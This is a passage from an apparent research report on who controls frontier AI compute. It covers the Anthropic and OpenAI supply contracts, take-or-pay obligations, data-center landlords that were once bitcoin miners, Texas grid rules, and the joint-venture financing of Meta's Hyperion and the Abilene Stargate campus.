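| First date for notice | After three months | January and March 2027 | After December 31, 2026 |
| Who may give notice | Either side | Either side | Either side |
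| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The delivery clause is the main difference between Anthropic's and Google's published terms. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic rented it, whereas SpaceX probably had to install much of Google's capacity over the summer. Google therefore had reason to insist on being able to end the contract if the chips never came.

Google has firmly committed to only a small part of the $30 billion. If SpaceX delivered on time and Google gave notice at the first opportunity, Google would pay for October through March, or about $5.5 billion. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, stresses that Google can leave in 2027, and so can SpaceX. Musk said in late November that Google wants more capacity, which suggests that Google isn't planning to leave, but the claim comes from the seller.

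### How OpenAI left a single supplier

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's compute could grow only as fast as Microsoft built or rented machines for it. In October 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Reddit that limited compute was delaying its products. Under exclusivity, Microsoft could hold OpenAI back by adding less capacity than OpenAI wanted, without suspending or terminating service.

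In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity for OpenAI with a right of first refusal. OpenAI soon began to sign with other suppliers. CoreWeave agreed in March to supply up to $11.9 billion of compute, and two further orders raised the figure to $22.4 billion by September. That month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Oracle would supply about $300 billion of compute over roughly five years.

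In the renegotiation of October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to buy compute from any supplier. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The programming interface that developers use to reach OpenAI's models still had to stay on Azure until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

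A week later, Amazon signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with OpenAI. In February 2026 the two companies expanded the deal by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

The April 2026 renegotiation with Microsoft removed the remaining restriction on sales, so OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive, but it lasts until 2032 and would still be valuable if OpenAI moved all its computing away from Microsoft.

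The four suppliers' announced or reported totals add up to about $710 billion, of which Oracle accounts for 42%, Microsoft 35%, Amazon 19% and CoreWeave 3%. These percentages are only a rough guide to dependence, because the contracts last for different periods and the totals don't show how much OpenAI must pay regardless of use. Still, they suggest that OpenAI is much less dependent on a single supplier than before 2025, when one company could stop its growth. Losing Oracle, the largest supplier, would now remove perhaps two-fifths of OpenAI's planned purchases. That capacity would be hard to replace quickly, but OpenAI could keep working under its other three contracts.

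### What Anthropic must pay, and what may never arrive

Anthropic's registration statement shows the same problem in more detail because it separates some firm commitments from uncertain ones. The latest amendment, dated November 10, lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. About half falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The more detailed breakdown comes from the November 2 amendment, which listed a total of $895.4 billion.

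The firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle, so it bears the risk that it won't need the machines. These minimums total $276.2 billion, or 31% of the November 2 figure. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver. The cloud companies therefore bear the risk that they can't supply the machines.

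Another $213.8 billion, or 24%, is conditional or open to termination. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), by Cape Fear Advisors, lists several of the conditions. The neocloud Nscale has promised only its best efforts to finance its part. Another neocloud, Lambda, must secure a lease on a building, or $34.9 billion of its contract ends. The deal with the chip designer AMD depends on agreement over price, financing and capacity.

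In most of these examples, the conditions give Anthropic little flexibility. If Lambda fails to get its building, Anthropic saves $34.9 billion but gets no machines, and it can do little about the cause. In a new warning to investors, Anthropic says that providers who can't borrow may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing.

Anthropic may not have to pay everything outside the $213.8 billion conditional group. It expected only $4.3 billion of that group to fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. But SpaceX alone would bill about $9 billion at the full rate from July through September 2027, when neither of the two agreements is certain to still be running. Those payments therefore can't all be in the conditional group. Either Anthropic left the months it could cancel out of its total, or it counted them with the firm commitments.

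The remaining commitments include TPU leases, such as the one from AI XPV Platform. Leasing chips gives the lab control over particular machines for longer than SpaceX offers, but the lab has to find buildings and power for them.

Take-or-pay contracts commit Anthropic to paying for compute even if it doesn't use it, but its own customers have no matching obligation. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them may cut their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the financial squeeze that would result if demand slowed. Take-or-pay could then harm the lab more than any supplier's right to cut it off, because the lab would have plenty of compute but not enough money to pay for it.

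### Which side depends on the other?

Short-term capacity accounted for $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than comparable compute under its longer contracts. It intends to replace the short-term capacity as its long-term supply comes online.

SpaceX reported that an unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the same quarter, also about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Neither company's filing connects the two figures. If both figures cover the same machines, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending, and Anthropic provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue. Because short-term compute costs more, SpaceX's share of the machines would be less than half.

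SpaceX has the advantage at first because it can give notice from January 2027, while nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional supply is due after September of that year. Anthropic's firmer long-term contracts were expected to provide about $45.8 billion of compute in the year to that September, compared with $37 billion for a full year of SpaceX compute at the December rate. Losing SpaceX in the spring would therefore leave a gap that Anthropic couldn't fill from the conditional contracts. Anthropic might have to restrict customers or delay a model, though its other suppliers would keep most of its work running. A supplier with this much of a lab's capacity can also demand a higher price without giving notice.

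SpaceX's dependence is harder to judge because it varies with how easily the company could find another tenant. In a letter explaining why it hadn't filed the agreements, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to others because of a shortage of frontier compute, or use the machines itself. Google's contract supports this argument, as does the experience of Nscale, a two-year-old company. In the summer, Nscale lost Microsoft as a prospective customer for its planned campus in West Virginia. Anthropic took the site, and its $45 billion contract is now the largest in Nscale's order book, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

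The same contract shows how a supplier can come to depend on its customer. Nscale needs loans to build the campus, and its lenders will rely on Anthropic's promise to pay. If Anthropic left, Nscale would have to replace its largest customer while still owing money for the site. SpaceX is less dependent on Anthropic because it has rocket and satellite businesses and its own AI model. A glut of compute would strengthen Anthropic's bargaining position with both suppliers, but it would hurt Nscale much sooner. In October Musk predicted a wave of failures among neoclouds that can't borrow. The forecast serves his interests because he sells competing capacity, but if he is right, Anthropic will lose some of the alternatives it needs when negotiating with SpaceX.

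Shareholdings also affect how much pressure a provider can put on a lab. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed over $100 billion for up to 5 GW of Amazon's compute, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Amazon withheld that compute, it would lose both a customer and part of its investment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12%, which limits the influence it could gain through votes. Google has more leverage, because it can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic missed those targets, it could have all the machines it had reserved at Google and still lack some of the money to pay for them.

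## What do the owners of the site, the power and the building control?

Anthropic relies on Fluidstack to house more than a gigawatt of leased TPUs. Fluidstack is a neocloud that rents five sites from companies set up to own them. Most of the developers behind those sites used to mine bitcoin.

### What a tenant rents

The tenant of a powered shell fits out the building. In colocation, the landlord also supplies and operates the cooling, backup power and security. A tenant signs a build-to-suit lease before construction, so that the developer builds to the tenant's needs. The result can be a shell or a finished colocation site.

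A build-to-suit tenant depends heavily on its landlord until the building is ready. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, an industry analysis, gives the example of Nebius, a neocloud that promised Microsoft capacity at a site in Vineland, New Jersey, where another company owns the land and builds the shell. Nebius owes Microsoft damages if it delivers late, even though it doesn't control the construction.

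Rent reflects how the landlord and tenant divide the work. The neocloud Nscale leases a Texas site from the former miner Ionic Digital and handles the conversion itself. It pays $65 a month per kilowatt of grid power, or about $90 per kilowatt of critical IT load. Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner in New York, where the landlord pays for a finished data center, average about $153 per kilowatt of critical IT load.

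The Texas lease is also triple-net, which means that the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The tenant therefore takes on most of the running of the site. One exception, according to Ionic Digital's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), is the substation that powers the whole campus. Ionic still manages the substation's maintenance, at Nscale's expense, so the landlord's staff or contractors keep physical access to it.

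### Why bitcoin miners became landlords

Bitcoin mining needs large amounts of cheap electricity, so miners spent years acquiring land, substations and grid connections. They already had power when AI companies began to look for it. The miner Ionic came out of the bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius in January 2024, and its largest site, in Ward County, Texas, had a 234 MW connection.

Renting out that connection pays much more than mining with it. Ionic mined 1,331 bitcoin in 2025, 716 of them in Ward County, which accounted for about $73 million of its mining revenue. Nscale will pay $182.5 million a year in rent after an 18-month ramp-up, and it also pays for the electricity.

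Core Scientific, another miner, now earns 92% of its revenue from colocation and plans to stop mining by the end of 2026, according to *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (Chowdhary, 2026).

### Five sites for Anthropic

A separate project company borrows the money to build each of Fluidstack's five sites. Fluidstack rents the finished capacity and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google promises the landlord's lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying. The load and debt figures below come from Epoch AI, and the information on guarantees comes from Measured AI.

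| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Project debt | Google's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | All rent, no disclosed cap |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | Follows the rent, peaking near $7.8 billion |
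| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | |

At the first three sites, Google's guarantee matches the debt but covers only 14 to 48% of the rent. It therefore protects the lenders far better than the landlord's shareholders, who would lose the profit they expected from the remaining years. The guarantees at River Bend and Meridian Arc protect much more of the landlord's income.

Fluidstack is now both landlord and tenant at Abernathy. It already owned 49.9% of the project company and bought TeraWulf's 50.1% in July 2026, though another developer, Aligned Data Centers, owns the land.

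### What happens at Lake Mariner if the rent stops

TeraWulf is putting up three buildings at Lake Mariner, a coal plant that became a bitcoin mine. Their critical IT loads are 42, 162 and 162 MW, which add up to 366 MW rather than the 378 MW given by Epoch AI. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's lawyers, values Fluidstack's ten-year leases at about $6.7 billion, or $16 billion if it uses all its options to extend.

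TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the agreement between Google, Fluidstack and the landlord for the first two buildings. The landlord, Akela Data, is a TeraWulf subsidiary that owns the buildings but holds the ground only under a sublease. Fluidstack starts paying rent and Google's promise takes effect when Akela completes a building. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction.

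If Fluidstack misses a payment, Akela must notify Google before ending the lease. Google then has 15 days to say that it will pay, and must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. If nobody cures the default, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google gets 30 days to verify the facts and choose what to do. It can pay the overdue rent and become the tenant, or let the lease end and pay a termination fee. If Fluidstack is behind on rent but not insolvent, Google can also keep paying the missed rent and decide later.

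Under the agreement, Google has to take over the lease during the first six years unless the installed equipment can draw less than half of an agreed load. The summary at the front of TeraWulf's filing instead describes a free choice between the takeover and the fee.

The termination fee goes straight into an account agreed with Akela's lenders. In return, Google receives part of the landlord:

Google's share of Akela = termination fee ÷ total cost of developing the site

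TeraWulf expected to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or about $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion for the first two buildings. Google's backstop for those buildings was $1.8 billion. A fee near that limit would give Google most or even all of Akela. The maximum fee varies with the date, and TeraWulf left the schedule out of its filing, so a later default might give Google a much smaller share.

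A takeover would matter more to Anthropic, because Google would replace Fluidstack as the building's tenant. Google would have to offer continued access, on commercially reasonable terms, to any Fluidstack customer that has equipment there and a contract for at least 200 MW. If the customer only leases the equipment, Google would have to make the same offer to the equipment's legal owner. This access would last at most 12 months, after which the agreement lets Google give the space to someone else or use it for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. Google would still have reasons to keep Anthropic, since it owns roughly 14% of the company and profits from Anthropic's use of TPUs.

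Google also received rights to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares, some 8% of the company, at one cent each. After the third building raised the backstop to $3.2 billion, those rights grew to cover about 14% of the company, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. A stake that size brings votes and a share of the profits but is too small to control TeraWulf. Google's power over the buildings comes mainly from its right to take over the lease.

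### Nvidia's guarantee and Microsoft's place in line

Nscale rents Ionic's Ward County site for 126 months and plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips there for Microsoft. Ionic owns the land and the power connection, Nscale runs the site, and Microsoft uses the compute.

Nvidia guarantees the rent for the first five lease years, up to $860.3 million, and Nscale's parent company guarantees the rest. Nvidia's guarantee covers five and a half calendar years because the first lease "year" lasts 18 months. The $860.3 million is 44% of the $1.95 billion that Ionic expects from the original lease. Ionic's filing mentions no right for Nvidia to take over the building, so Nvidia seems to carry a large risk without the position Google has at Lake Mariner.

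If Nscale becomes insolvent, its main customer, called the "anchor customer", has 30 days to decide whether to take over the lease for the remaining term. Ionic's filing doesn't name this customer, but Measured AI identifies it as Microsoft, the obvious candidate because Nscale is building the site for it. By taking over the lease, Microsoft could keep the building without owning it, but it would still need a right to the chips inside.

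The filing names Microsoft as the holder of an option on more power at the site from late 2027. Nscale granted that option but has only a right of first refusal on most of the future power. Nscale must lease another 89 MW if Ionic can supply it, but Ionic pays no penalty if the power never arrives. Microsoft's option therefore has value only if Ionic obtains the power and Nscale can pass it on.

### CoreWeave tries to buy its landlord

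CoreWeave runs its chips almost entirely in buildings that other companies own, and it leases about 590 MW at five Core Scientific sites. In 2024 it offered about $1 billion for Core Scientific, which refused. In July 2025 the two companies agreed on a price of $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave (2025) announced that the deal would give it ownership of about 1.3 GW of grid power. Its stated aims included eliminating lease costs and gaining "greater control over a critical power footprint", according to ROI-NJ's *CoreWeave to acquire Core Scientific* (2025).

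Core Scientific's shareholders rejected a takeover by CoreWeave, its tenant, on October 30, 2025. Price explains the result better than any wish to stay independent. Each Core Scientific share would have become 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share, with no adjustment if CoreWeave's price fell. The offer was worth $20.40 a share in July. Based on the trading prices in Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025), it was worth about $17 just before the result, when Core Scientific traded at nearly $21. According to Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025), Core Scientific's largest outside shareholder, Two Seas Capital, had opposed the deal, as had the advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis.

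CoreWeave lost no capacity when its purchase of Core Scientific failed, because its leases didn't depend on the vote. By March 2026 it had more than 50,000 Nvidia chips at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. But it missed out on the rent savings and the right to decide who gets Core Scientific's future power. CoreWeave has since bought a data center in New Jersey for $322 million and is building its first one from scratch.

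Core Scientific kept its independence but relies on CoreWeave for most of its income. It also has heavy debt, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*. CoreWeave advanced much of the construction money and recovers up to $1.5 million per megawatt by paying only half of each monthly fee until it has used up the credit. The credit totals $859 million across the five sites.

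### When does a landlord have leverage?

TeraWulf's staff could physically lock Fluidstack out of Lake Mariner, but the company could hardly afford to. It pays about $248 million a year in interest on the $3.2 billion of debt, at 7.75%, out of rent that averages $670 million a year. A lockout would stop the rent, and the lenders, who hold the buildings as collateral, could then enforce their claims against TeraWulf.

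If a tenant defaults, the landlord could ordinarily evict it and, because powered buildings are scarce, find another at a higher rent. At Lake Mariner, Google can prevent this by taking over the lease at the existing rent. Even if Fluidstack breaks some other term of the lease, Akela must give Google 30 days' notice and a chance to step in before ending it. Ionic has more freedom to end its tenant's lease. It may end Nscale's lease over unpaid rent, lapsed insurance or another continuing breach, and its filing describes the customer's step-in right only for insolvency. Ionic also had no debt in March 2026, so no lender could object. But Nscale is its only data center tenant, and Ionic would have to replace the rent.

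A landlord has the most leverage over capacity it hasn't yet promised to anyone. TeraWulf used this leverage in Kentucky, where it signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion directly with Anthropic. The deal involves neither the neocloud Fluidstack nor a Google guarantee, so lenders will have to judge Anthropic's credit on its own.

Tenants' options to extend their leases limit landlords' leverage when the first term ends. Fluidstack can keep the Lake Mariner buildings for up to 20 years, so Akela can't threaten to lease them to someone else after ten. Nscale also has a ten-year option, but at the market rent, so Ionic can charge more if power is still scarce in 2037. Debt can also outlast the first term. At four of Fluidstack's five sites, scheduled payments leave 60 to 85% of the debt to repay or refinance at the end, which will give lenders another chance to set conditions. Hut 8's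 debt at River Bend is the exception, because the rent pays it off within the lease.

### Who can turn off the power?

A landlord that honors its lease can still lose the electricity it promised. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT manages the network that carries about 90% of the state's power demand. Senate Bill 6, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, lets ERCOT direct the local utility during a grid emergency to make large customers with backup generators either run those generators or cut their demand. ERCOT must first use all the reserves it can buy on the market, except those that keep the grid's frequency stable.

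A data center with enough backup power and fuel could therefore comply and keep all its chips running, but a site without generators might have to stop. TeraWulf designed Lake Mariner to work without diesel backup and relies on two high-voltage lines instead. The Texas law doesn't apply in New York, but a similar order there could leave the operator little choice but to shut machines down.

Crusoe, a developer, is building a data center beside a wind farm in Texas, and state regulators have ordered the site to cut its load in an emergency without compensation. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". That should be long enough for a training run to save its progress. Crusoe and the company that will operate the site objected that taking all of it offline was disproportionate, but the commissioners largely adopted a judge's recommendation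 against them.

The state's Public Utility Commission can also have a data center disconnected for causing trouble on the grid. If many large sites switch to backup power when the voltage dips, the sudden fall in demand can knock power plants offline. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that the commission voted 5-0 to make these sites stay connected through brief disturbances. Sites that fail to do so could be ordered to disconnect. Technology companies say compliance could cost them billions of dollars.

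Control over new connections can affect a site for much longer than an emergency power cut, which should end when the shortage does. Under a rule published by the Texas Secretary of State, when a data center wants to share a site with an existing power plant, the commission may approve the plan, attach conditions or refuse it. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the request, and the commission has another 60 to decide.

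In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas also approved a new process for handling the large number of electricity requests from data centers (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026). Ionic wants to raise the Ward County site's power capacity from 234 to 700 MW by the end of 2027. The increase depends on ERCOT, the local utility and two nearby grid projects, so neither Ionic nor Microsoft can decide when the extra power will arrive.

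## Who directs a campus owned by a joint venture or special purpose vehicle?

TeraWulf decides what the landlord at Lake Mariner does, because the landlord is its subsidiary. Many larger campuses belong to a joint venture, a company that two or more investors own together. An investor often holds its share through a special purpose vehicle (SPV). Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, both have joint ventures as landlords. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital holds most of the equity in each through its funds, but it doesn't choose any of the work the computers do.

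### Why a campus gets its own company

A separate company lets outside investors pay for one campus without buying shares in the whole technology company. It can also borrow much more, relative to its assets, than the technology company would. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Hyperion's debt at about 90% of its asset value, compared with 25% for Meta at book value.

The sponsor may also be able to keep that debt off its balance sheet if it doesn't have to consolidate the vehicle, meaning add the vehicle's assets and debts to its own accounts. Technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets in about 18 months, according to Quinn Emanuel. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this helps Meta because investors value it like a software company and might pay less for its shares if it looked more like a builder.

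Hyperion's bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. One point on $27 billion comes to about $5.4 billion over 20 years, and Meta pays this through higher rent.

Another reason for the separation is to protect the campus if a sponsor goes bankrupt, since the sponsor's creditors shouldn't be able to seize property that belongs to a different company. This protection depends on a "true sale", a real transfer of ownership. If a court decided the transfer was a loan in disguise, it could make the assets available to the sponsor's creditors. Even a true sale protects only the building, and a bankrupt sponsor that is also the tenant may stop paying rent.

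### Shares, votes and contracts

Suppose Larkfield's landlord is a joint venture in which an investment fund holds 80% and a developer holds 20%. The fund would normally receive 80% of the profit, but its voting power depends on its agreement with the developer. They might each appoint half of the board, or the fund might appoint most of it.

The agreement would also list reserved matters, which are decisions that need a particular investor's consent even if the board approves them. These commonly include selling the campus, taking on more debt, changing the budget and replacing the manager. The developer could then veto a sale despite holding only 20%. This right lets an investor block a decision but not make a different one alone.

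Much of the daily authority comes from a management contract and a lease rather than from shareholdings. Under the management contract, the venture pays a manager to build or run the campus, and that manager may be the minority investor. The lease lets a tenant use the data halls, and a tenant that brings its own chips also decides what runs on them.

Even if the fund bought the developer's 20% and controlled every board seat, it would have only a landlord's rights, because those are the only rights the venture has.

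### Who builds, manages and occupies Hyperion

Meta started Hyperion alone and brought in Blue Owl in October 2025. According to Meta (2025), Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and took out about $3 billion in cash. For Meta to end up with 20% after taking out that cash, its contribution must have been worth around $4.75 billion.

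Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its money. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) lists the debt as $27.3 billion and the borrower as Beignet Investor LLC. Quinn Emanuel and Van Nieuwerburgh both treat Beignet as the joint venture, but a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by longform.social describes it as a holding company for Blue Owl's portion. Meta's announcement fits the *Journal*'s description better because it describes the debt as funding part of the capital that Blue Owl raised.

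If so, the bondholders lent to the 80% shareholder, one level above the company that owns the buildings. They lent $27.3 billion, which is more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development costs. Some of the difference may cover interest, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. Blue Owl's equity is only about $2.5 billion to $3 billion, and that comes largely from outside investors. Quinn Emanuel reports that New York and Pennsylvania state pension plans have invested in the fund behind the deal.

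Meta manages the construction and will manage and occupy the entire finished property. The venture's budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers for this 2.064 GW campus would cost $45 billion to $54 billion, depending on whether the 2.064 GW includes power for cooling. The venture would therefore own about a third of the finished site by value and none of the chips.

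Meta's role as manager also weakens the landlord's physical control. Larkfield's landlord could break the lease and cut off the cooling, but at Hyperion, Meta's own staff or contractors would have to do that. Blue Owl would first need to replace Meta as manager, and the terms Meta has announced don't specify when it could do so. They also don't cover board seats or reserved matters.

### Four-year leases and a $28 billion guarantee

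Meta's leases at Hyperion start in 2029 and run for four years, with options to extend them to up to 20 years in total. Meta's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), puts the initial commitment at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that it can give up only part of the campus.

The bonds don't mature until 2049, so four years of guaranteed rent would not satisfy the lenders. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that a tenant can refuse, according to Clifford Chance. So Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta leaves. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits this promise with starting a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch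 below Meta.

If certain conditions are met, the most that Meta would owe on a property is

guaranteed amount − fair value at that time

or nothing if the property is worth more than the guaranteed amount. The guaranteed amounts add up to about $28 billion at first and fall over time. Suppose the total has fallen to $25 billion in 2033 and Meta gives up the whole campus. If the campus is then worth $15 billion, Meta owes up to $10 billion. If it is worth $26 billion, Meta owes nothing. The guarantee lasts 16 years, long enough to cover all four dates on which Meta can leave.

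Van Nieuwerburgh describes the payment as the gap between the guaranteed amount and the actual sale price, whereas Meta's filing uses fair value in place of the sale price. The difference could matter a lot if a careless seller accepts less than fair value, because Meta would pay for the shortfall under Van Nieuwerburgh's description, while the venture and its lenders would bear it under the filing's.

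Meta's maximum loss is $45.99 billion, made up of the $28 billion guarantee, the $12.31 billion of rent, the $2.37 billion book value of its stake and roughly $3.3 billion it still expects to put in. Its 20% share of the development costs is only $5.4 billion, so Meta carries far more of the risk than its equity share suggests.

Meta has since repeated the arrangement with BlackRock for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced the same 80/20 split, four-year leases and management role, with a guarantee of about $13 billion on development costs of about $14 billion.

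### Does Meta control the venture?

US accounting rules have a special test for companies in which voting rights don't settle who is in control. The newsletter writers deepquarry and McKenna (2026), in *Beyond the hype*, quote the version used by EY, Meta's auditor. A company must consolidate such an entity if it has both

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and
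- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta could lose $46 billion, so it would be hard to argue that it fails the second part of the test. It leaves the venture and its debt off its balance sheet because it doesn't have the power to make the decisions that most affect the venture. Meta concluded that those are the decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with later tenants and selling individual properties.

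A reasonable argument for this is that, while Meta is the tenant, the venture should earn about the same rent whether Meta trains a successful model or leaves its chips idle. The large uncertainty is how much the campus would earn without Meta, which could matter as early as 2033 because the lease is for four years.

Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal* found the accounting implausible, partly because Meta is building the campus for its own specialized needs. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre ‘Strains Credibility’* quotes him as writing that the result "looks too good to be true, and it probably is". Meta's position has two further weaknesses. Remarketing happens only if Meta decides to leave, so Meta controls whether anyone else can exercise the power that supposedly matters most. The guarantee also protects the venture from much of the loss if remarketing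 goes badly.

Van Nieuwerburgh calls the accounting treatment a form of regulatory arbitrage. He argues that Meta records neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability, although one of the two is certain to come due. "Certain" is slightly too strong, since Meta could leave when the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount and owe nothing further, but his broader criticism holds. A tenant normally counts rent from a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and Meta records nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. Both judgments can be correct if Meta doesn't know whether it will stay, and in that case its investors see much less debt than it may end up paying.

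EY accepted Meta's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. Deepquarry and McKenna caution against reading that label as an accusation and take no position on whether Meta is right. The financial news service IFR reports that the rating agencies Moody's and S&P also disagree over leasing of this kind. Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five hyperscalers, more than two-thirds of it not yet on their balance sheets.

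The accounting test can't determine who has operational control, because it depends on who can change the venture's profits. Meta could be right not to consolidate Hyperion and still direct every computing job there from 2029.

### Four companies at Abilene

The Abilene venture began with two buildings. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024), a developer that also runs its own AI cloud, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for 206 MW of capacity. Funds from Blue Owl's real estate business and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, would sponsor the project, while Crusoe would design, build and operate it. According to Measured AI, Crusoe sold 92.3% of the venture to Blue Owl's real estate arm that month and kept 7.7% and a $13 million development fee.

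In May 2025 the same three companies announced a second phase that brought the project to $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). The campus now has eight planned buildings and 1.2 GW of power. The 92.3% may not apply to all of it because the sale came before this expansion. Sacra, a research firm, breaks the financing down into $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity. Debt is therefore about two-thirds of the total, compared with 90% for Hyperion.

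Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes the campus as fully leased to one hyperscaler. Oracle also supplies and installs the chips, up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200s per building, and rents the computing capacity to OpenAI. In 2024 Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft would act as an intermediary between Oracle and OpenAI to preserve its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. Microsoft would then have had some control over the compute without owning or leasing anything on the site. It gave up that exclusivity in January 2025.

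OpenAI decides which models to train on the machines it rents. Oracle runs the cloud service, chooses the hardware and could look for another customer if OpenAI left, so it has the strongest operational control. Crusoe operates the building and could physically stop the machines, though it owns only a small part of the venture. Blue Owl has the largest stake but is the least involved in running the computers. Dividing Abilene's roughly 1.02 million H100e by equity would credit Blue Owl with about 940,000, even though Oracle supplied the chips.

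### What does Stargate own?

Stargate is a $500 billion AI infrastructure project led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI introduced it in January 2025 as a new company, but none of the identified owners at the Abilene campus is a company called Stargate. The joint venture owns the buildings, while Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI the models. Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* points out that the Stargate announcement didn't mention Crusoe, which was building the campus.

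The Stargate name also covers campuses with different lenders. Quinn Emanuel lists a $38 billion debt package for two Stargate-related data centers in Texas and Wisconsin and an $18 billion loan for another in New Mexico. Adding up everything called Stargate gives an estimate of how much compute the partners plan to make available to OpenAI, not how much any one owner holds.

Data centers at the same location can also serve different companies. In March 2026, Microsoft signed up for 900 MW at a second Crusoe campus in Abilene. Measured AI's projected total of 2.1 GW for the site includes Microsoft's 900 MW, so using the total for OpenAI's Stargate would overstate Stargate's capacity by about three-quarters.

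### What can a majority investor block?

| Decision | Hyperion | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs run | Meta | OpenAI, on capacity rented from Oracle |
| Which chips to install | Meta | Oracle |
| How to run the building | Meta, as manager | Crusoe, as operator |
| Whether to leave when the first lease term ends | Meta, in 2033 | Oracle, after 15 years |
| Whom to rent or sell to if the tenant leaves | The venture, without Meta in control | The venture, probably with Blue Owl in control |

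Blue Owl's strongest rights are likely to concern the property and its financing. An investor with a board majority or the relevant veto rights could block a sale of the campus, new debt, spending on an expansion or a cut in rent. At Hyperion, Blue Owl can't refuse a renewal, because the option belongs to Meta. It also couldn't demand computing capacity in return for approving routine decisions that the lease leaves to Meta.

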